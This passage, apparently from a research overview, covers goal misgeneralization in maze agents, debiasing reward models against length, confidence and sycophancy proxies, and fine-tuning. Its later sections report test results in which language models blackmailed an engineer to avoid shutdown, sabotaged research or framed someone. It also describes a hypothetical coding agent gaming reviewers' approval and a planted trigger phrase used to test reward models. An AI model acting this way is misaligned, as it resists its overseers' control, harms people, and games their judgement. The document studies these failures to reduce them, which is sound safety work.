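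In their setting, a share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing, and in the rest, pursuing the proxy does not reduce the return on the intended goal. After training, the agent enters an environment where a higher share β of levels is C-distinguishing. Training rarely finds the best policy, so they allow it to stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best.

Their first theorem is that when α is no larger than ε, at least one policy that is good enough for training pursues the proxy perfectly in the new environment. Its average return there is more than βC below the best. The proof is that a policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the training levels that don't distinguish the goals and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α.

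Suppose that 1% of the training levels distinguish the goals and that training may stop once the policy's return is within 0.02 of the best. Ignoring the intended goal lowers the return by at most 0.01, so a policy that ignores it still counts as near-optimal. If 90% of the levels in the new environment distinguish the goals and C is 0.5, the same policy loses more than 0.45 in return there.

The theorem shows that training can produce such a policy, but not how likely this is. The agent also isn't guaranteed to be safe once α exceeds ε. If the goals disagree in a tenth of levels (α = 0.1) and training tolerates an average loss of 0.02 (ε = 0.02), an agent can fail completely in a fifth of the disagreement cases, because this lowers its average return by only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. In general, an agent within the tolerance can fail completely in a share ε/α of these cases. Even if a designer makes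 half of all levels disagreement cases, they would have to train to within 0.005 of the best return to rule out complete failure in more than 1% of those cases.

### The shares that random sampling needed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents in three simple worlds. In each, a mouse moves through a small maze with randomly placed walls.

| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Levels where the goals usually disagree | Share needed with random sampling |
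|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top-left corner | The cheese is away from the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | The cheese and dish are apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | There are 10 keys and 3 chests instead of 3 and 10 | About 10% |

The researchers varied the share of levels where the goals disagreed from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and used eight seeds in Cheese in the Corner. The standard method, *domain randomization*, draws new levels at random throughout training and keeps this share fixed. When the share was too low, agents still scored well in levels where the goals agreed. In levels where the goals disagreed, they did badly at the intended goal but well at the proxy, so incompetence alone doesn't explain their poor scores.

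A large number of disagreement levels did not make up for a low share. The training settings in the two cheese worlds imply about 1.6 million levels per run, so at a share of 1%, an agent in Cheese in the Corner trained on roughly 16,000 levels with the cheese away from the corner. It still tended to learn the proxy. Much longer training helped slightly in Cheese on a Dish.

It isn't clear why Cheese on a Dish needed a much smaller share. The researchers had even made the dish easier to notice by including it six times in the agent's input. One possible reason is that the network still has to locate an object to reach a dish, but can learn to go to a fixed corner by locating only the mouse and the walls. Whatever the explanation, the 2% that worked in CoinRun isn't a safe rule for other environments.

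These thresholds also come from averages over seeds, so they don't establish a reliable margin. Even if all eight seeds had succeeded at some share, the results would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31% at the 95% confidence level.

### Simple policies, more data and unlucky seeds

A theory of learning from limited data helps explain why the share matters so much. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) studied an idealized learner that balances a policy's *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the return the policy earns, against its complexity. They measure complexity by the *local learning coefficient*, λ, which is lower when a larger range of weights gives nearly the same performance.

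With little data, a simple policy with higher regret can win. A more complex policy with lower regret takes over once the number of episodes n passes a critical value, where

$$\frac{n}{\ln n} = \frac{\lambda_I - \lambda_P}{G_P - G_I}.$$

Here G is regret, I is the intended policy and P is the proxy policy. If the proxy policy loses reward only in disagreement cases, the difference in regret is proportional to α. As an invented example, suppose the intended policy's complexity is higher by 50 and the proxy policy loses 0.5 in each disagreement case. The intended policy then wins after about 9,100 episodes when α is 0.1, but after about 117,000, nearly 13 times as many, when α is 0.01. The formula resembles the compression rule for classifiers, with lost reward in place of extra bits.

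The researchers tested the theory's general predictions in an open grid based on Cheese in the Corner. Agents often learned in stages. They first moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Next they headed for the top-left corner, taking the cheese if it was on the way. Finally, they went straight for the cheese. Regret fell sharply between stages while estimated complexity rose, as the theory predicts. But the theory describes an ideal statistical learner, and nobody has yet worked out its exact relationship to gradient descent, so designers can't use the formula to calculate a safe α for a real agent.

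Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, later trained agents in this grid from 105 random seeds and showed how much the learned policy depends on the seed. They placed the cheese at random in 60% of episodes and in the corner in the rest. After 5,000 training steps, 35% of the agents had learned the cheese-seeking policy. By the end of training, after about 16,000 steps, 91% had learned it (96 of 105).

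The margin in this experiment was smaller than 60%. When the cheese is placed at random in the 11 × 11 grid, it lies on a shortest route from the mouse to the corner about 29% of the time. An agent that goes to the corner and takes the cheese on the way therefore behaves perfectly in about 57% of training episodes. The margin over this stronger proxy is about 43%, which was not enough for nine of the 105 seeds, though more training might have changed some of them. The researchers used plain REINFORCE and chose settings that consistently produced the corner-seeking stage, so the 91% success rate is not typical of other agents.

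### Searching for the agent's failures

A program could find the right cases automatically, so designers wouldn't have to guess them. This is the idea behind *minimax expected regret*, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared with random sampling. One program, the agent, learns to play levels chosen by another, the *adversary*, to maximize the agent's regret.

Suppose the agent has learned to go to the corner. Its regret is zero when the cheese is there, because no policy could do better, but high when the cheese is elsewhere, because another policy could have reached it. The adversary therefore picks more levels with the cheese away from the corner, without being told about the corner. As the agent learns to find the cheese, its regret in those levels falls, and the adversary moves on to levels where the agent still does badly.

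The adversary has to look for high regret, not just low reward. If the cheese is behind solid walls, every agent scores zero and the level is useless for training, but its regret is also zero because no policy could do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that training to maximize worst-case return can still lead to goal misgeneralization when some levels offer little or no reward to any policy.

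Their second theorem gives a guarantee for minimax regret that doesn't depend on α. If the agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average return is within ε of the best possible in any new mixture of the levels available to the adversary. The guarantee holds because an agent that can see the whole level can in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of zero loses at most ε on average, however common the disagreement cases become. With the same tolerance of 0.02, a policy that loses 0.5 in even one kind of level is no longer good enough, because the adversary can choose that kind every time.

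The guarantee weakens in proportion to the regret the adversary fails to find. It can also weaken when the agent can't see everything relevant. For example, the cheese might be behind the left door in one level and the right door in another, with no visible difference between the levels. No agent can choose correctly every time, so some regret is unavoidable. If this unavoidable regret is larger in the adversary's mixture than in the new environment, training can stop before the agent performs as well as it could in the new environment.

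### How well the search worked

Practical methods only approximate this ideal adversary, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two of them. *Prioritized level replay* draws levels at random, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores the 4,096 with the highest estimates. The agent trains only on the stored levels. This can greatly increase the share of disagreement cases in training, but the method can replay a case only after drawing it at random.

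The other method, ACCEL, also edits the stored levels. It might move a wall or the mouse's starting position, and it keeps the new version if the estimated regret is high enough. In the main experiments, the edits didn't turn levels where the goals agreed into levels where they disagreed, but once ACCEL found a disagreement level, it could make many variants of it.

Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return. One estimate is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level. The other is exact and is computed by a program written for each world. In the cheese worlds, the program finds the shortest path, and in Keys and Chests, it compares 21,600 possible orders for collecting the keys and opening the chests.

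In Cheese in the Corner, every version of both methods learned the intended goal when disagreement levels made up only 1% of the original mixture, while random sampling needed about 10%. Some versions worked at lower shares. ACCEL with the exact calculation avoided goal misgeneralization in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. It also succeeded with no disagreement levels in the original mixture when the researchers let its edits create them.

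The researchers tested one agent from each training setup in Cheese in the Corner by moving the cheese around a fixed maze. Some agents coped with the cheese in some positions but performed badly with it in others. Estimating regret for the search also took extra play, which roughly doubled the training time.

ACCEL did worse than random sampling in Keys and Chests when it used the agent's own best result to estimate the highest possible return. Disagreement levels there have only three chests, so the agent rarely achieves a high return by chance, and the estimate is too low. For example, if an agent usually earns 1 point in a level where 3 are possible, and has never earned more than 1.2, its true regret is 2 but its estimated regret is 0.2. ACCEL may then discard the level.

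More generally, the same regret estimate is zero for any level in which the agent has never reached the cheese, because the agent's best and current results there are both zero. A search that relies on this estimate can therefore easily miss levels in which the agent always follows the proxy.

### Which disagreement cases help most

Selecting cases by regret may miss the most useful ones, even when regret is calculated exactly. In their later study, Elliott and colleagues measured how strongly the network would respond if a starting position became slightly more common. While the agents were still moving up or left at random, two small groups of positions stood out. In one, the cheese was immediately to the right of the top-left corner and the mouse was against the left wall. The other was its mirror image, with the cheese just below the corner and the mouse against the top wall.

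The researchers removed these positions, about 20 of the 14,520 possible ones, and trained 100 new agents. The percentage that learned the cheese-seeking policy fell from 91% to 67%. As a control, they removed the corresponding positions at the opposite corner, and 89% of 100 agents still learned the policy. The share of cases where the goals disagreed was almost the same in all three conditions, so the drop came from which cases the agents saw.

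A likely explanation is that these positions were near misses. An agent moving up or left ended beside the cheese and needed only one unusual step to reach it. In many other positions its regret was similarly high because it also earned nothing, but it would have needed many unusual moves in a row to find the reward. As in the fork example, a disagreement case has little effect if the agent hardly ever tries the right action. Designers may therefore do better to start with cases where the agent narrowly misses the intended goal, then add harder ones.

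### Access to the cases and correct rewards

An adversary can only use situations that the simulator can produce. If every level has the cheese in the corner, choosing levels more cleverly won't help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that simulators and AI-generated environments can already cover a very wide range of situations. They also expect the method to improve as AI does, since more capable systems should be better at finding an agent's failures.

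Regret would be harder to measure if the method were extended to language-model agents. For a coding agent, a level might be a programming task, and no shortest-path calculation gives the best possible result on an open-ended task. Developers would have to estimate it, and their estimates could have the kind of error that misled ACCEL in Keys and Chests.

The reward must also favour the intended goal in the disagreement cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it does, but acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in these same unusual situations. The margin is α(2q − 1), where q is the share of disagreement cases with the correct reward. If q is 0.3, a search that raises α from 0.01 to 0.5 lowers the margin from −0.004 to −0.2. An adversary could even seek out the faulty cases, because an agent with the intended goal would earn too little reward there, which would look like high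 regret. Further training on those cases would push the agent towards the proxy.

Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent whose designers want it to write useful changes to software, but whose actual goal is to get people to click the "merge" button that accepts them. The two goals disagree when a change looks good to reviewers but doesn't do what they asked for. If the reward comes from the reviewers' approval, adding more of these cases will strengthen the proxy goal unless the reviewers learn to recognize them.

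## Reward models: removing the correlation between proxies and preferences

Developers want a reward model to learn what makes an answer good, but it also learns anything else that predicts people's choices. If people tend to pick answers that are longer, neatly formatted, confident or close to their own opinions, these features become proxies for quality. A language model trained on the reward model's scores can then earn reward by producing answers with these features.

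### How a proxy gains weight

Developers usually fit a reward model with the preference formula given earlier, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. The loss for one pair is

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where y_w is the answer the rater preferred and y_l is the other one. As in a classifier, each pair pushes the two scores apart with a strength equal to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong choice.

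The simplest possible example is a model that gives the longer answer w extra points and ignores everything else. Suppose the preferred answer is longer in 70% of pairs. Those pairs push w up by 1 − σ(w), and the other 30% push it down by σ(w), so the average push is

$$0.7\,(1-\sigma(w)) - 0.3\,\sigma(w) = 0.7 - \sigma(w).$$

Training converges when σ(w) = 0.7, so w = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. If the preferred answer were longer in half the pairs, w would be zero.

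Adding a better feature doesn't remove the model's weight on length. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a linear classifier whose features err independently, and the same mathematics applies here. Each feature's weight depends only on its own odds of being right. A measure of quality that matches the rater's choice in 90% of pairs gets a weight of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, and length keeps its 0.85. This fit is statistically correct, because length helps predict the rater's choice. The weight on length does harm only when the score is used as a reward, because padding an answer then increases the reward.

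*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) explains that more data of the same kind doesn't help either, because the reliance on proxies comes from the distribution of the preference pairs. The paper studies *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but DPO's loss has the same form as a reward model's.

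These correlations are common in real data. In one collection of 700,000 preference pairs, the preferred answer was longer about 60% of the time. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, for other proxies. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each model could otherwise answer correctly, the models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

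### Balancing pairs and adding ties

The most direct remedy is to balance the pairs. If the longer answer won in 70 of 100 pairs, a developer can discard 40 of those 70, or keep all 100 and give each pair a weight of 0.71 if the longer answer won and 1.67 if the shorter one did. Both methods bring the length-only model's w to zero. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Singhal and colleagues tried length balancing and other changes to the preference data in an earlier study, the changes either made the reward model less accurate or left a substantial correlation with length. Balancing also becomes harder as the list of proxies grows. Three yes-or-no proxies divide the pairs into eight groups, and ten divide them into 1,024, many of which will be almost empty.

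Developers can instead make new pairs in which only one thing changes. If two answers have the same length but differ in quality, the pair strengthens the weight on quality and has no effect on w. If two answers are equally good but differ in length, the developer labels them a *tie*, and training pushes their scores together. When a share τ of the pairs in the length-only example are ties, w settles where

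$$\sigma(w) = 0.7 - 0.2\,\tau.$$

With half the pairs tied, w falls from 0.85 to 0.41, and with 90% tied, to 0.08. A developer therefore needs many ties to remove the proxy almost completely, but in this example no number of ties can make the weight negative.

Moya and colleagues looked for ways to use fewer ties. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally, and its effect grows with the gap between the scores. They therefore trained a model on the ordinary pairs first, then chose either the ties with the largest gaps or those they calculated would most reduce reliance on the proxy. In models ranging from linear ones to large language models, the selected ties reduced this reliance about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones. Their calculation assumes that the ties have a small total weight, because the effects of similar ties partly overlap.

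### Separating proxies inside the reward model

Chen and colleagues changed the reward model instead of the data. Theirs, ODIN, has two outputs, or heads, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). During training, the sum of the two has to predict the rater's choice. The loss also includes the term

$$|\rho(r_Q, L)| - \rho(r_L, L),$$

where L is the answer's length and ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. This term falls as the length head becomes more correlated with length and the quality head less so. A further term keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles, so that they draw on different parts of the network's internal representation. After training, the developers discard the length head and use only r_Q as the reward.

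In the test data, the preferred answer was longer in 66% of pairs. ODIN's quality score had a correlation of only −0.03 with length, and it predicted the raters' choices almost as accurately as an ordinary reward model (69.2% against 70.1%). But it matched the raters' choices in 82.4% of pairs when the preferred answer was longer and in only 45.4% when it was shorter, compared with 86.8% and 39.3% for the ordinary model.

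One possible reason for the remaining gap is that ODIN measures the correlation across answers to different prompts. A score can be unrelated to length overall and still be higher for the longer of two answers to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in another method, which estimates the effect of length and subtracts it from the finished scores. On a set of open-ended requests, this method reduced the average strength of the overall correlation with length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same request, however, the four strongest of the five reward models now favoured shorter ones. On maths problems, all five favoured longer ones.

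Fein and colleagues had more success by removing length from the reward model's internal activity. They subtracted the average activity for concise correct answers from the average for verbose correct answers, treated the difference as the direction that represents verbosity, and deleted that direction before the model calculated its score. The average strength of the correlation between length and score among answers to the same open-ended request fell from 0.10 to 0.04. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to maths problems, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

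A more restrictive design builds the score only from criteria that people can read. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used preference data to fit a weight to each criterion in a rubric. The preferences came from an AI model, Gemma, guided by the constitution written for Anthropic's Claude models. That constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could forbid positive weights on undesirable behaviours. A rubric also leaves the reward model less room to learn proxies that aren't in the rubric.

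### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (*RRM*, 2024) reduced reliance on proxies without having to list the proxies first. They made new training pairs by combining each prompt with answers to other prompts. In their labels, an answer written for the prompt beats one written for another prompt, and two answers written for other prompts tie. If the prompt asks for a pancake recipe, for example, a long essay about Rome with bold headings ties with a one-line note about tyres, and the recipe beats both. Length and bold type can't predict these labels because the labels depend only on which answers were written for the prompt.

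This produced 14 new pairs for each original one. The researchers took a random half of them and kept those where an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, which increased the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. Accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known winners, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions and safety, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Language models trained with the new reward model gave shorter answers, and their length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Nearly all of this improvement remained when the researchers left out the ties.

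Liu and colleagues also created a proxy by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred answers in training. They then added the phrase at random to newly generated answers and had each reward model pick the best. The model trained with the extra pairs was less likely than the ordinary one to choose an answer because of the phrase.

The method works only for proxies that don't depend on the prompt. An answer that flatters the user's stated opinion fits the prompt, so it beats every unrelated answer just as an honest one would. The new pairs therefore don't train the reward model to stop rewarding agreement.

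### Rewriting answers to change their quality

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists the components of quality instead of the proxies. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to identify five attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. The language model then rewrites existing answers to make one attribute better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Each rewrite should change only that attribute, but making an answer clearer may also make it longer. Crome therefore also matches pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, so that the extra length alone doesn't raise the reward.

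The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model three times with each method. They also tested the models on reWordBench, which changes the RewardBench pairs in ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing them or adding typos or irrelevant text.

| Method | RewardBench (mean and standard deviation of three runs) | reWordBench | New pairs from the training source |
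|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.22% ± 0.56 | 59.97% | 74.55% |
| RRM | 82.54% ± 0.12 | 64.68% | 75.20% |
| Crome | 87.84% ± 0.09 | 72.71% | 74.02% |

A developer who tested only on pairs like those in training could miss the difference. On those pairs (last column), the proxies still predict preferences, and Crome does slightly worse than the other two methods.

These reward models read both answers together and picked one. With the standard Bradley–Terry design, which scores each answer separately, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank to 2 points, and Crome did worse on difficult chat questions. The small standard deviations describe average accuracy, so they don't show whether every run ignored the same proxies. Even if all three runs did, the failure rate could still be as high as about 63% at the 95% confidence level.

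Crome also didn't make the reward model safe to optimize against. When the model chose the better of two answers to harmful prompts, the chosen answer was harmful 32.2% of the time. This rose to 39.4% when it chose from 32 answers. With ordinary training, the rate rose from 32.8% to 42.1%, so Crome only made the increase smaller.

### When the correction goes too far

Some proxies are partly related to quality, and simple balancing can then create the opposite bias. As an invented example, suppose raters care only about completeness and choose the more complete answer 90% of the time. The longer answer is more complete in 80% of pairs, so it wins in

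$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

of them. A reward model that can measure completeness gives length no weight, because length adds nothing once completeness is known. But a developer who notices the 74% might balance the pairs to 50%. This subtracts ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05, from the weight on length. The reward model now prefers the shorter of two equally complete answers 74% of the time, although the raters had no such preference.

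This kind of over-correction may already have happened. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models chose correct answers to maths problems over wrong ones, using a concise version of each correct answer (171 words on average) and a verbose one (477 words). An older reward model was more likely to choose the correct answer when it was verbose. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was verbose, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to it.

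Fein and colleagues' standard is that length should not affect an answer's score when correctness is the same. Longer answers can still score higher on average if they contain more of what the user needs. A developer can check for over-correction by lengthening correct answers without changing their content and testing whether the reward model becomes less likely to choose them.

Reward models should also keep giving some weight to a confident tone, since it is useful when it reflects the chance of being right. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between an answer's correctness and the level of confidence the reward model preferred for it. Completely removing the directions for stated confidence raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Removing half of each direction kept the second model's correlation at 0.35.

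Agreement with the user is harder to correct because it deserves reward when the user is right. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. Deleting a single direction wasn't enough because the model's internal representation mixed useful information with agreement.

### When several proxies remain

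All methods that target a named proxy can remove only the proxies a designer suspects, and removing one can make another more harmful. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested image classifiers on UrbanCars, a dataset they built of car pictures in which both the background and another object were proxies. They found that reducing a classifier's reliance on one proxy could increase its reliance on the other.

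Alavi's linear model offers one explanation. Suppose quality matches the rater's choice in 90% of pairs, while length, confident tone and agreement with the user each match it in 80%, with independent errors. The model then gives quality a weight of 2.20 and each proxy a weight of 1.39. The better answer's lead in score starts at 2.20, rises by 1.39 for each proxy that favours it, and falls by 1.39 for each proxy that favours the worse answer.

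| Proxies removed | Lead when all three proxies favour the worse answer | Lead when only length favours the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.96 | 0.81 |
| Length | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Length and tone | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| All three | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Removing length improves the worst case, but not enough to fix it. It also makes the reward model wrong in the cases in the last column, where length had been offsetting the other two proxies. Once tone is also removed, the better answer always scores higher, because agreement alone can't outweigh quality. Alavi proved that in this model, removing another proxy never makes the worst case worse, and that the better answer scores higher in every case when the weight on quality exceeds the combined weight of the remaining proxies. Image networks with four planted proxies showed the same pattern.

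The example also shows that measuring the margin over each proxy separately can be misleading. Quality has a margin of 0.1 over each of the three proxies. But their majority vote is right in 89.6% of pairs, so if "follow the majority" counts as a proxy, quality's margin over it is only 0.004.

Real proxies aren't independent, so the effects of removing one are harder to predict. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour answers that endorse such behaviour.

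Lamparth and colleagues also tested a length penalty in reinforcement learning, training a 3-billion-parameter language model on a reward model's score minus a penalty for each token. They ran four seeds at each of three penalty strengths. At the highest strength, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither multiple-choice accuracy nor sycophancy changed by a statistically significant amount. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their pre-training-run levels, so the penalty caused these changes. The researchers attribute them to a shift from one proxy to another, since hedging takes up space and reward models already favour confident answers. Some of the lost accuracy may come from answers being too short.

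### Finding proxies without a list

RRM and Crome avoid listing proxies, but each relies on an assumption instead. RRM assumes that quality depends on the prompt and proxies don't, and Crome assumes that a language model can name what makes an answer good and change it without changing anything else. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, as Alavi points out, the same training data can fit two accounts of the world in which different features are the proxy.

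Another approach looks for the reward model's mistakes. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searched for answers on which a reward model fails and added them to its training data, which made it harder to exploit. Alavi's own method compares examples that are difficult for a classifier with those it gets right confidently, and uses language models to suggest how they differ. It then edits the suggested feature to see whether the classifier's output changes. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, the method beat those that use proxy labels when it could choose from a library of exact edits. When it had to generate the edits itself, it improved on ordinary training in five of six benchmarks, in runs from three seeds, but did worse than with exact edits.

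Generated edits can go wrong by changing the quality of an example while keeping its old label. In Alavi's linear model, the worst case stays right as long as the share of faulty edits is below

$$\frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1},$$

where p is how often quality matches the label and R is the combined weight of the remaining proxies. In the example with three proxies, the limit is 12.5% if agreement is the only one left and 50% if none are. If two are left, the formula gives a negative number, so even perfect edits aren't enough.

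Whichever method developers use, they need to know whether it removed the proxy or replaced it with another. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that the usual tests check only for known proxies. For reward models, Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from an over-correction or a shift to another proxy, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The outcome also depends on the language model later trained on the reward, which may produce answers unlike those in the test.

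Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing at least two different language models against the corrected reward model, then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of their answers as well as their true quality. None of the 30 published studies they reviewed reported enough to confirm that a correction worked. Even with this test, the models could shift to a proxy it doesn't measure.

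## Fine-tuning: teaching the intended behaviour and its reasons across varied situations

A reward model shapes a language model indirectly, by scoring its answers. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers instead show the model the answers they want, and training makes each word of those answers more probable. Developers can check the examples before training, which avoids some of the errors a grader makes, but even flawless examples can be consistent with several goals.

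### What good answers leave open

Suppose developers want a model to be honest, and every training example resembles the first row of this invented table.

| Situation | "Be honest" | "Sound honest" | "Behave well in cases like these" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks about a citation the model made up | Admits it | Admits it | Admits it |
| A user asks about an error that nobody could detect | Admits it | Hides it | Probably admits it |
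| Working alone, the model deletes a file by mistake | Reports it | Reports it if someone is likely to notice | Anything |

All three goals produce the same answer in the first situation, so each has a predictivity of 1 and the intended goal's margin is zero. In the second situation, "sound honest" produces a different answer from "be honest". Only the third situation distinguishes "be honest" from "behave well in cases like these". That last goal puts no limits on what the model does in unfamiliar situations, so the model falls back on whatever tendencies it already had.

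A pre-trained model has many such tendencies, because it has learned to continue text by and about all kinds of people and characters. Fine-tuning may therefore work largely by selecting among them. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, discuss one version of this idea, the *persona selection model*, which treats training as a search for the sort of assistant that would have given the answers in the data. For an ideal statistical learner choosing between two tendencies, A and B, the calculation would be

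$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, A)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, B)},$$

where xᵢ is the prompt in example i and yᵢ is the answer. Say A is "be honest", B is "sound honest", and pre-training has made B nine times as likely as A. An example that both tendencies make equally probable multiplies the odds by 1, so a million of them leave the odds at 1 to 9. If A gives the demonstrated answer to a disagreement case with a probability of 0.9 and B with a probability of 0.1, that case multiplies the odds by 9. Four such cases bring them to 729 to 1 in favour of honesty.

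The formula simplifies real training, which can strengthen parts of several tendencies at once and produce a model that follows different ones in different contexts. It still makes two useful predictions. An example shifts the odds only if it is more probable under one tendency than under the other, and the starting odds can outweigh a lot of data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* supports the second prediction. It tested models for more than 30 cognitive biases and found that models with the same pre-training resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data did.

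### Training on actions and training on reasons

In 2025 Anthropic reported that language models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this behaviour in the Claude 4 models mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of the training consisted of chats, while the test gave the model tools and let it act on its own. They think the model took the unfamiliar prompt for the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

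The researchers first tried training on cases like the test. They had Claude generate scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, then kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI didn't take the unethical option. Although every example showed the right action in a very similar situation, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

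They then generated new answers with an instruction added to the prompt, for instance to act openly and leave the final decision to humans, and deleted the instruction before training. The actions were as good as before, but the answers discussed the AI's values and obligations more. Training on these answers reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

| Extra training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size in tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour on the test |
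|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with good actions and reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, but more of them | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

In the advice examples, the user is the one with the dilemma. They could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round some form of oversight, and the model helps them think it through. These examples matched the result of the largest test-like dataset while using about one twenty-eighth as much text. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it using the relevant part of its *constitution*, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19%, almost its original level.

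The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated audit, ahead of models trained on either the small or the large set of test-like cases. Kutasov and colleagues report that training for the right action in test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour on audits outside the training material. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model, shows the same pattern. It was trained on test-like cases and almost never blackmailed anyone on the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Training on test-like cases can therefore leave developers worse informed, because it removes the misbehaviour they were using to detect the problem.

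Training on advice worked very well, even though the examples gave the intended goal no margin over one proxy. A model that advises users wisely but behaves badly itself would fit them perfectly. Presumably the model learned the intended goal anyway because pre-training had already taught it to link the advice a character gives with how that character acts, since the two usually go together in human writing. If so, the result depended on pre-training favouring the intended goal, and developers can't assume it will do so whenever the fine-tuning data fails to separate that goal from a proxy.

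### Documents, stories and unused tools

Developers can also try to change a model's leanings themselves. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on AI-written documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated what the AI was thinking and how it kept its composure. The stories weren't about blackmail or similar traps, but a large, well-made mixture of documents and stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Training on the documents plus about 12,000 stories cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone.

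A model might learn to recite a constitution without following it. In these experiments, models that recalled the text better also blackmailed less, which suggests they had learned more than the words. But they answered differently when the researchers asked what "you" believe than when they asked what Claude believes. The gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, so the model had not fully taken on the character the documents describe.

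To test whether the improvement would last, the researchers trained four versions of a small Claude model further with reinforcement learning on harmlessness. The versions first trained on constitutional documents and good examples stayed ahead. If that holds more generally, developers could use a model's behaviour after a low-compute round of fine-tuning to help predict the outcome of later training.

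A simpler change addressed the gap between chats and tool use. The researchers took reinforcement-learning environments in which a user makes a harmful request and, without changing the request, added tool descriptions and longer, more varied instructions. Although the tools were no use for the request, mixing in these environments made behaviour on the blackmail-type tests improve faster, by a small but significant amount. When no safety example contains tools, "be careful in plain chats" fits the data as well as "be careful". Adding tools to some of the examples, even if they go unused, breaks the correlation between careful behaviour and plain chats.

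### Correct answers that teach cheating

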